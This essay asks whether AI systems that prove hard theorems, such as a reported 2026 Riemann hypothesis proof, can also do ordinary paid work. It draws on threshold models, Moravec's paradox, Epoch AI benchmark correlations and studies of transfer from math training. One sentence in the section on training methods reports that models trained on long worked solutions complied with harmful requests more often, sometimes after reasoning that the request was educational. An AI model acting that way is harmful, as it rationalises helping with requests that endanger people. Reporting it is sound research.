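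In a simple model, each task needs a certain level of mathematics, and mathematical skill above that level adds nothing. Let m be the mathematical level of a worker or an AI system, let mᵢ be the level that task i needs, and let vᵢ be what an employer pays for the task. A worker or system can earn vᵢ if m is at least mᵢ and it has everything else the task requires. Its total earnings are the sum of vᵢ over the tasks it can do. Raising m adds earnings only from tasks whose mᵢ lies between the old m and the new one.

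Handel's figures suggest that a system that has mastered everything short of calculus has enough mathematics for about 95% of American jobs. AI systems passed that point before they reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. In this threshold model, any further progress, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, could matter directly only to workers in the other 5%, most of whom probably need no mathematics beyond what an engineering degree covers. If those workers spend a tenth of their time on advanced mathematics, it takes up 0.5% of all working time.

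The other requirements then matter much more. Suppose a system has enough mathematics for 980 out of 1,000 quantitative tasks, but can handle the messy data, persuasion and so on in only half of those, so it can complete 490. With unlimited mathematical ability it could complete 500, assuming it could handle the other requirements in half of the remaining 20 tasks too. With its present mathematics and all the other abilities, it could complete 980.

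The model is too simple in at least two ways. First, a system can know how to do a calculation and still sometimes get it wrong. If it makes an error in 1% of steps, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 90%. So training on hard mathematics could make a system more valuable if it also made the system more reliable at easy mathematics.

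The model also holds a system's other abilities fixed as its mathematics improves. If training on proofs made the system better at handling messy data, that would be transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. The system could then do much more work, even though that work doesn't require proofs.

### Where advanced mathematics does limit results

Some jobs require much more mathematics. A cryptographer needs to know whether an unpublished attack exists. In parts of finance, a firm with a better way to price a complicated contract can make money from rivals who misprice it. Chip designers sometimes need a proof that a circuit gives the right answer for every possible input, because there are too many inputs to test. In 1994, a division fault in Intel's Pentium chip led the company to set aside $475 million, mostly to replace chips. Chipmakers have since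 relied more heavily on formal proofs of arithmetic circuits.

Optimisation, the search for the best way to use limited resources, is perhaps the clearest case. The mathematician Martin Grötschel studied a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute. Faster computers sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of roughly 43,000.

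Few people do this kind of work. The US has about 110,000 operations research analysts (who work on optimisation), 80,000 computer hardware engineers, 40,000 computer research scientists and 2,000 mathematicians, according to rounded figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. There is no good count of cryptographers and mathematical researchers in finance, but 50,000 seems a reasonable guess. The total is about 282,000 people, or 0.17% of the roughly 170 million American jobs.

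The 0.17% figure may be too high, because many of these people mostly apply known methods, or too low, because it leaves out physicists and many engineers. Even five times that share would be under 1% of jobs.

This work's share of employment understates its economic importance, because one better algorithm can run on millions of computers. The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres is one example. Better mathematics could therefore be worth a lot in these fields even if it doesn't enable AI to do many more jobs.

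### Could cheap mathematics create new uses?

Surveys of existing jobs can't show what people would do with mathematics if it cost almost nothing. Employers design jobs around the workers they can find, and even moderately good numeracy is scarce. The OECD's *Adult numeracy skills* reports that in the 2023 survey only 14% of adults reached the top two levels, which involve tasks such as working with ratios, interpreting complex graphs and judging statistical claims. Employers also seem to want more mathematical skill than their workers have. HR Grapevine's *Math matters* (2025) describes a Gallup survey of 2,831 American managers, 85% of whom wished the people they supervised had at least one more mathematical skill.

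Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year running delivery vans, and better routes would save it 3%, or $30,000. If a consultant charges $50,000 a year to plan the routes, the firm won't hire one. If an AI system does it for $500 a year, the firm gains $29,500. A survey taken before then would have recorded nobody at the firm using optimisation, so the threshold model would have left out the whole benefit.

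Software is a larger example. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At $100,000 per person-year, that is about $230 per line, which hardly any software company would pay. If proofs cost a few cents per line, proving ordinary software correct might become normal, and some AI mathematics start-ups are betting on this.

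This is a good objection to using today's jobs as a limit on what mathematical AI could be worth. But in both examples, the mathematics only has to become cheaper, not much more advanced. Route planning uses methods already in textbooks, and most proofs about software are long and tedious rather than deep. A system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would save the van company more money than a weaker system only if it found noticeably better routes.

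People also may not use something even if it is cheap. In Handel's survey, 40% of workers used spreadsheets, but only 12% used features such as equations and macros, which cost nothing extra. The van company would still need accurate addresses, realistic delivery times and drivers willing to follow the plan. Before a machine can prove that software does what it should, somebody has to state exactly what it should do.

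## If an AI can prove the hardest theorems, can it do easier paid work?

Munchau (2026) published *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job* ten days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out. He wrote that he was less worried about mathematicians, whom he expects to spend their time making sense of AI proofs and asking new questions, than about everyone else. He also recalls a 2024 remark by Sutherland, who later logged the checking of the proof at MIT. Sutherland said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and that by the time one could, mathematicians' jobs would be a minor concern.

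The inference in Munchau's title runs from harder work to easier work. A strong version of the argument starts from how little mathematics most jobs need. Professional mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes this kind of work as "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". A system that can do it should have far more than enough ability to process an invoice. People also already use such systems to write letters and summarise contracts, so their abilities extend beyond mathematics.

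Many sceptics had also said in advance that an event like this would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He objects to people who respond to each new success by claiming that nobody ever doubted it would happen and then naming a harder test.

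Probability theory partly supports him. Suppose that in 2024 someone thought there was a 30% chance that AI would take over most office work by 2035, and a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2026. If they would have lowered the 30% to 25% had no solution come, they had to raise it to 50% when one did to be consistent, because 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%. Someone who would have stayed at 30% either way is also consistent, but should be able to give a reason that doesn't depend on knowing the result.

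### When the inference is valid

When the threshold model includes several abilities, a system can do a task if it reaches the required level in each one. A system that can do the harder task can therefore do the easier one too, provided the harder task needs at least as much of every ability. But if the easier task needs more of even one ability, a system with just enough of each for the harder task will fail the easier one.

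Take two abilities, deduction and handling unstated context, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Unstated context is what the people involved take for granted and haven't written down. A bookkeeper doing a small firm's month-end account may have to know that one customer always pays two invoices in a single transfer, or that the owner agreed on the phone to let another customer pay late. Here is how a system with 10 for deduction and 3 for context would do:

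| Task | Deduction needed | Context needed | Result for a system at (10, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the theorem | 9 | 1 | Succeeds |
| Do the month-end account | 2 | 5 | Fails |
| Do the account with all the context written out | 2 | 1 | Succeeds |

The account needs far less deduction than the theorem, and most people would call it easier, but it needs more context than the system can handle. The proof shows only that the system scores at least 9 for deduction and at least 1 for context, which isn't enough to predict how it will do on the account.

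As the last row suggests, one way round the problem is to write the context down, but this may not save much work. If the account takes a bookkeeper four hours and writing out everything relevant takes three, using the system saves one hour at most. People also can't put everything they know into words, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in 1966. An experienced bookkeeper, for example, may notice that a payment looks odd without being able to say why.

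This model is too strict in one respect, because a strength can sometimes make up for a weakness. A system that is very good at deduction might work out from two years of bank statements that the customer pays two invoices at a time. But it can't deduce what the owner agreed on the phone if the records contain no trace of the call.

### Why it works fairly well for people

Employers often make this kind of inference about people, and it works fairly well because human abilities tend to be correlated. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later psychologists found the same for almost every pair of mental tests. On the SAT, the American college admission test, mathematics and reading scores correlate at roughly 0.7, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

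The size of the correlation matters a lot. Take someone who is three standard deviations above average in mathematics, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. If both abilities follow a bell curve, these are the chances that the person is also good at something else:

| Correlation between the two abilities | Chance of being above average in the other | Chance of being in the top 16% |
|---|---|---|
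| 0.7 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 46% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% |

An employer can be fairly confident that an outstanding mathematician will also read well if the correlation between the two abilities is 0.7. If it were zero, mathematical ability wouldn't help predict reading ability. We can't assume that the correlation in humans applies to AI systems, but researchers can measure how closely their abilities are correlated.

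The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. They took the mathematics part of the SAT by the age of 13, several years before most people do. In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 of them who had been in the top 1% for their age, about four decades after the test. By then 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. The whole group had also obtained 681 patents. Lawyers and executives depend heavily on language and judgement, so those who reached these positions had abilities beyond mathematics.

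Test scores can't explain all of the children's later success, since those who enter a talent search often have educated parents and good schools. The test also covered school mathematics, which is very different from research. An earlier report on 2,409 gifted children, by Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow, found that those who were stronger in mathematics than in language were more likely to succeed in science and technology, while those with the opposite pattern were more likely to succeed in the humanities.

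Michael Spence explained in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) why employers might reward a qualification that teaches nothing they need. Suppose a capable worker is worth $200,000 to a firm over several years and a less capable one $100,000, but the firm can't tell them apart at an interview. A mathematics degree costs the capable worker $60,000 in fees and effort, but it costs the other worker $130,000 because the same exams take much more effort. If the firm pays graduates $200,000 and everyone else $100,000, the degree raises pay by $100,000, so only the capable worker gains by getting one. The firm is therefore right to treat the degree as a sign of ability.

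The signal works because the degree costs less for people who are better at the job. AI developers can train a model specifically on mathematics, and the cost of that training may have little to do with how well the model keeps accounts. In Spence's example, if anyone could get the degree for $10,000, both workers would get it and the firm could no longer use it to tell them apart.

The software engineer Goedecke (2026) describes a similar change within mathematics in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*. Outsiders can't judge whether a new mathematical concept is any good, and even experts may need decades, but anyone can understand that somebody solved a famous problem. Solving one usually required new ideas, so a solution was a good sign that the solver had valuable ideas. AI may now be solving such problems by brute effort, without new ideas that people can use. Almost 5,000 mathematicians,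 including 25 Fields Medalists, have signed a declaration that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

Goedecke compares this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. He isn't sure that AI proofs lack new ideas, and he gives almost no weight to claims that language models can never have any. But solving problems and having ideas can be separate skills. For Bessis, the hard part of one easily proved theorem was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts to express it. If success at proofs is an uncertain guide to other mathematical skills, it is probably a worse guide to skills outside mathematics, such as bookkeeping.

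### Moravec's paradox

AI researchers learned decades ago that a task can be hard for people and easy for computers, or the other way round. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already run reasoning programs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students. But the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

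In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution, which had spent hundreds of millions of years improving how animals see and move, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

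In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a computer would need to run roughly 100 trillion instructions per second to match everything a brain does. But people are so inefficient at arithmetic that a computer could match them at it with less than one instruction per second. Chess fell in between, as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power.

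Moravec didn't give a figure for proving theorems, but in a 1997 passage reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, he imagined human abilities as a landscape and placed theorem proving in the foothills, next to chess. Social interaction and hand-eye coordination were among the mountain peaks.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, explains why this ordering seems wrong to us. We tend to judge how hard something is by how much better the best people are at it than a typical person. Evolution has made nearly everyone good at walking, so walking looks easy, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. He suggests using this gap to help predict what AI will do first. The larger the gap between typical and outstanding people with the same training, the sooner we should expect AI to do the task.

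In December 2024 Erdil therefore expected AI to take over the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science earlier than most other work. This partly answers Aaronson's complaint about people who discount each success after it happens, because Erdil published his reason for expecting early success in mathematics before any AI had produced a major frontier proof.

However, this reasoning gives office workers little reason to feel secure. Erdil also expected AI to take over software engineering and large parts of senior management relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Preparing month-end accounts takes no manual skill, so if it is hard for AI, the reason must be something else, such as how developers train these systems or what information the systems have.

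### Training on problems with clear answers

Mathematics is a checkable field: a computer or a person can test answers cheaply and reliably. That suits it to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to success more likely. If a model tries each of 100,000 problems 16 times, and each check costs one cent, marking all 1.6 million attempts costs $16,000. If the attempts were month-end accounts instead, and an accountant on $60 an hour needed half an hour to judge each one, the marking would cost $48 million.

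The computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, suggests that the lack of a good way to check AI's work may limit it in fields such as law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately which ones it won, but nobody can give immediate, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. Developers can use another AI model to grade the arguments, but its judgement is usually less reliable than a proof checker's.

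A frontier problem in mathematics also usually has a complete statement and a clear test of success. Mathematicians knew exactly what the Riemann hypothesis claimed long before anyone proved it. In much paid work, people spend a large part of their time finding out what the problem is. Willison (2026) quotes a scene by Florian Herrengt in which programmers ask AI to fix the same bug for the fourth time. Even Claude Fable can't fix it, and the person who wrote the feature doesn't know where its data comes from. The scene is only an illustration, but many programmers will recognise it.

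De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that human proofs are often full of gaps and unspoken assumptions that other mathematicians know how to fill in. A system that turns such a proof into Lean has to fill them in too, so it must be able to handle some unstated context. But much of the missing knowledge is in other papers and textbooks, which a model can learn from. It is much less likely to have learned anything about a particular firm's customers.

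Paid work also involves learning on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Patel has argued for a year and a half that AI models are less productive than they could be because they lack basic learning abilities. This is one employer's experience. Patel isn't generally sceptical about AI, since the same conversation includes a defence of a forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

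A calculation shows why learning matters so much for a job like this. Suppose a new human editor's first episode needs 20 corrections, and each later episode needs 20% fewer than the one before. An AI editor needs only 8 corrections on its first episode, but it doesn't learn, so it needs 8 on every later one too. From the sixth episode onwards, the person needs fewer corrections than the AI. Over 50 episodes, the person needs about 100 corrections and the AI needs 400.

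An AI system can keep notes on past corrections, which would help when its employer can explain what was wrong. A useful note about why a joke needed another half second is harder to write. Proving a theorem at the frontier of mathematics requires little learning from such corrections. OpenAI's agents had to discover a lot during their 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, but they didn't have to learn a client's taste, and their job ended when the proof was complete.

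### Is Moravec's paradox true?

Narayanan found that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox properly. A fair test would sample from all possible tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. He argues that researchers mostly discuss tasks where the two differ, because those are the interesting ones. The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly attributes the paradox to our habit of judging by whichever examples come to mind first.

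The table below uses four of Narayanan's examples, with invented numbers for 1,000 tasks:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 400, such as judging how bright an image is | 100, such as playing soccer |
| Hard for people | 100, such as searching the web | 400, such as predicting stock prices |

In this example, 80% of the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI, compared with only 20% of the tasks that are hard for people. The correlation between human and AI difficulty is 0.6. But anyone who looked only at the 200 tasks like soccer and web search would conclude that the two were exact opposites. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would depend on which tasks we counted. Erdil also rejects the idea that human and AI difficulty are unrelated, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways.

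This makes it more plausible that an AI that can do harder work can also do easier work, but Narayanan doesn't accept that inference. He thinks reasoning systems do well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and that success there is a poor guide to open-ended work such as law or running a company. He doubts that reasoning is a single general skill. He wrote this in January 2026, before AI had solved any Millennium problem. The solutions since then don't refute him, because formal proof also has complete rules.

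Narayanan also warns against assuming that whatever is hard for AI now will stay hard. Computer vision used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox, until deep learning dramatically improved it around 2012. The same could happen with learning on the job.

### Long proofs and persistence

Long proofs also require skills that many jobs need, such as planning and correcting mistakes. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that the AI-written draft of the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages. If each page had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fatal mistake, we would expect 25 such mistakes, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 70 billion. The system is therefore very unlikely to have got everything right the first time. It must have been able to find and repair mistakes, and to keep a very long argument consistent.

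We can add persistence to the earlier model as a third ability. Say the theorem needs 10 for persistence and the account needs 4. The proof is then good evidence that the system has enough persistence for the account, which rules out one common reason AI systems fail at long jobs. But the account also needs 5 for context, and the proof only shows that the system has 1.

Mistakes are also easier to find in a Lean proof than in bookkeeping. When a step in the proof is wrong, the checker rejects it and shows where the problem is. Bookkeeping has some checks, since every transaction goes into the accounts twice and the two totals must match. That will catch a mistyped amount, but not a van repair entered in the wrong month or category. An AI that is excellent at fixing errors a checker has found may be much worse at noticing errors nobody has pointed out.

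However, today's systems are much more flexible than the chess machines that people often compare them to. Moravec estimated that matching Deep Blue's specialised chess chips would take a general-purpose computer about 3,000 times as powerful as the rest of the machine. The model OpenAI used for the unit distance problem was general-purpose. Patel notes that developers first got reasoning models to work on high-school mathematics and simple programming, and that people now use them in many other fields. This is encouraging evidence that the training method is useful in many fields, but it doesn't show that skill in one field transfers to another, because developers may have had to train the models separately for each kind of work.

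### Doing part of a job

Two of Munchau's own examples count against his title. He points out that AI has not replaced radiologists, despite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's famous prediction that it would, and he doesn't expect it to replace mathematicians either. AI has become good at reading scans and proving theorems, but radiologists and mathematicians also do other things, as do people in many of the jobs he worries about.

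But AI can reduce the number of jobs without being able to do any of them completely. Suppose an accountant spends 25 hours of a 40-hour week matching payments to invoices, which requires little context, and 15 hours on work that requires a lot. If AI takes over the matching, the remaining work of eight accountants is 8 × 15 = 120 hours a week, which three people can do. Whether the other five lose their jobs depends on how much more work clients want from accountants once accounting becomes cheaper, and on how long it takes to check the AI's work.

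Goedecke describes a similar change in software engineering in *You have to beat the models at something*. An average engineer in the 2010s was worth paying because writing code was expensive. Writing code now costs about $100 a month, so he asks what engineers can do that a model in their position wouldn't. An engineer who knows what the customers want, and which parts of an old system people are afraid to change, may be able to do such things even though the model is far better at mathematics.

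## How far does mathematical skill go with other skills in measured AI systems?

AI models that do well on mathematics benchmarks usually do well on others too. Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. That is about as high as the correlation between mathematics and reading scores on the SAT. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects.

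This could mean that mathematical skill carries over to other tasks. It could also mean that companies improve their models at everything at once.

### One score for many benchmarks

Because benchmarks agree so well, Epoch AI sums up each model in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average would be unfair, since different models take different benchmarks and a model could get a high average from easy ones. The index uses a method similar to one from educational testing, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied to AI. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, much as an exam board can compare students who sat different papers if enough of the papers overlap. The formula is:

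expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have difficulty 145.4. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, so a model with capability 140 should score 39% and one with capability 150 should score 59%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same models should score 25% and 72%.

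The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine what a single capability score leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to very different benchmarks, so it works as a measure of general capability. Only one other sum was distinguishable from random noise, and only barely. It had large positive weights on benchmarks where a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights on vision benchmarks and on Tier 4 of FrontierMath,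 Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers. Claude models scored highest on this second sum, the "Claudiness" of the title, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant pattern, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep version, models have one underlying ability, and raising it makes them better at everything. In the contingent version, models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent version, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and this hadn't made Claude equally strong in advanced mathematics. The harder-to-easier inference is much safer if the deep version is true.

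Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Its *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. On a software benchmark with a difficulty of 164 and a slope of 0.1, we would expect Astra to score 50% and Fable 5.1 to score 57%.

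These scores compare models with each other. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, a mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. So Astra's scores show that it compares better with other models in mathematics than in software, not that mathematics is easier for it. The 6-point gap is also modest. Overall scores rose by 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, so 6 points is about five months of progress.

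Claude models had the opposite profile for a long time. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that they did better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall scores predicted. The gap in mathematics had shrunk to within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and it seems to have closed since. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in early 2026, while the later Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. A weakness in one subject can evidently disappear within months. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic trained specifically for mathematics or whether mathematics improved along with everything else.

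### Why progress over time inflates the correlation

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Take four models with invented scores:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at office work. The correlation between the two skills across all four models is still 0.92, because both 2025 models beat both 2023 models at everything. An employer who relied on that correlation to choose between C and D would choose badly.

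Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time from the correlations between benchmarks. The study covered 19 models and five benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then measured how far each model scored above or below it. Most of the agreement between benchmarks remained, with the average correlation falling from 0.82 to 0.71 and the share of variation explained by a single factor falling from 90% to 77%. Contest mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.86, but school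 arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at only 0.47.

A straight line is a rough correction, since progress hasn't been steady. A company that outspends its rivals may also produce a model that is better at everything than others of the same date, whether or not one skill helps another. All five benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems, so they don't test work with messy records or customers.

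Krakauer also found hints that models are becoming more specialised. On four of the benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to be confident of a trend.

A general factor can also miss an ability that few benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July that uses a complicated board game to test whether models improve with experience. The models struggled, which fits Patel's complaint that AI models don't learn on the job. The models that produced the September and November proofs came later, so this result may be out of date.

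### What happens when a model trains only on mathematics

Experiments can show whether training in mathematics causes gains in other skills. If researchers train a model only on mathematics and its programming improves, the training must have caused the improvement.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using two different methods. One was reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The other was supervised fine-tuning, which amounts to imitation, since the model learned to reproduce correct solutions that a larger model had written. These are the average scores:

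| Type of benchmark | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

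Both methods greatly improved scores in mathematics and other reasoning. But imitation more than halved the average score on the simpler tasks, while reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues also checked more than 20 published models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred better.

In one of their examples, they asked each trained model for a resignation email with the title in double angle brackets, and compared its choice of words with what the original model would have preferred. After reinforcement learning, 14 words or parts of words differed, compared with 158 after imitation. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which help in working through a mathematics problem but not in a resignation email. Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because it builds on answers the model already produces.

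But some of the apparent transfer may not be real. The original model scored only 10.7 on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, and reinforcement learning raised this to 65.4. That one benchmark accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in other reasoning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same original model scored 54.3 on ACPBench, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this to only 66.1. Perhaps the scoring program in the earlier study didn't recognise the original model's answers. If so, training might have taught the model to present its answers properly more than to plan.

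This strongly affects Huan and colleagues' main measure, the transferability index, which is the average relative improvement on other benchmarks divided by the relative improvement on mathematics, multiplied by 100. If mathematics scores rise by 50% of their starting value and other scores by 10%, the index is 20. For reinforcement learning, the index for other reasoning was about 80, but it would be about 15 without ACPBench. The index for the simpler tasks was 29, but it would be about 5 without CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions on which the original model scored 10.

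A later study may have the same problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The model scored 9.2%, slightly worse than guessing, before reinforcement learning on mathematics and 45.7% afterward. The test includes law and history, which a model can't learn from mathematics problems, so the original model probably knew many of the answers but failed to give them in the right form.

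### Is the training method what matters?

Studies from 2026 have weakened the contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also found little transfer from imitation when a model went through the mathematics solutions once. Over eight passes, however, scores in several other subjects fell at first, then rose above their levels before training. Scores rose from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions.

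Hou and colleagues found that the amount of data matters too. In the usual comparison, reinforcement learning uses eight attempts at each problem, while imitation uses one correct solution. When they trained the model by imitation on the same number of attempts, about 138,000, it did roughly as well on general reasoning as after reinforcement learning. About 98,000 of those attempts had the wrong final answer, but they may still have contained useful steps.

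It isn't clear that the gains in other skills come from the mathematics itself. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target using only basic arithmetic. The model's scores rose from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming and from 44.1% to 53.0% in science. The researchers suggest that it learned general procedures, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. These procedures would be useful in a lot of paid work and would not depend on proving deep theorems.

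Models trained on long worked solutions also complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the request was educational. Weaker models gained little from the training or got worse, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better.

Transfer also depends on which model receives the training. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Gemma, an open model from Google, on the same mathematics problems. These are some of the scores before and after:

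| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. On eight of the 14, one model improved while the other got worse. Gemma gained little in mathematics, so it may have had little to transfer, but the training still changed some of its other scores considerably.

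Cheng and colleagues explain this by changes in which strategies a model chooses. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and exhaustive search half the time, and carries out both perfectly. Training on mathematics then makes it choose algebra 90% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 90% on a new task where only algebra works, but falls to 10% on one where only exhaustive search works. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

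Mathematics may still be better training material than most subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum accuracy that a model trained in one of four fields is statistically guaranteed to reach in another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other field, by up to 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered it for mathematics. But *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed after training in other subjects.

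*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on skills closer to office work. Training a model on proofs, with textbooks to consult, raised its score for reasoning with specialist knowledge by 4.5 points. Yet every version trained this way did worse than the original at carrying out procedures, a large part of many clerical jobs.

The models in these experiments are far less capable than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. Ren and colleagues found more transfer in stronger models, so the effect could be larger in frontier models. But companies train those models on many subjects together, and nobody has published a version of GPT-6 trained only on mathematics.

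### Scores on paid work

Researchers can also skip the question of transfer and test models on tasks from real jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals compare the model's work with an expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

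*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid for, such as architectural plans, animations and video games. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours and cost $200. A model's score is the percentage of projects where evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work.

This table compares the 2025 scores with results on that year's AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students:

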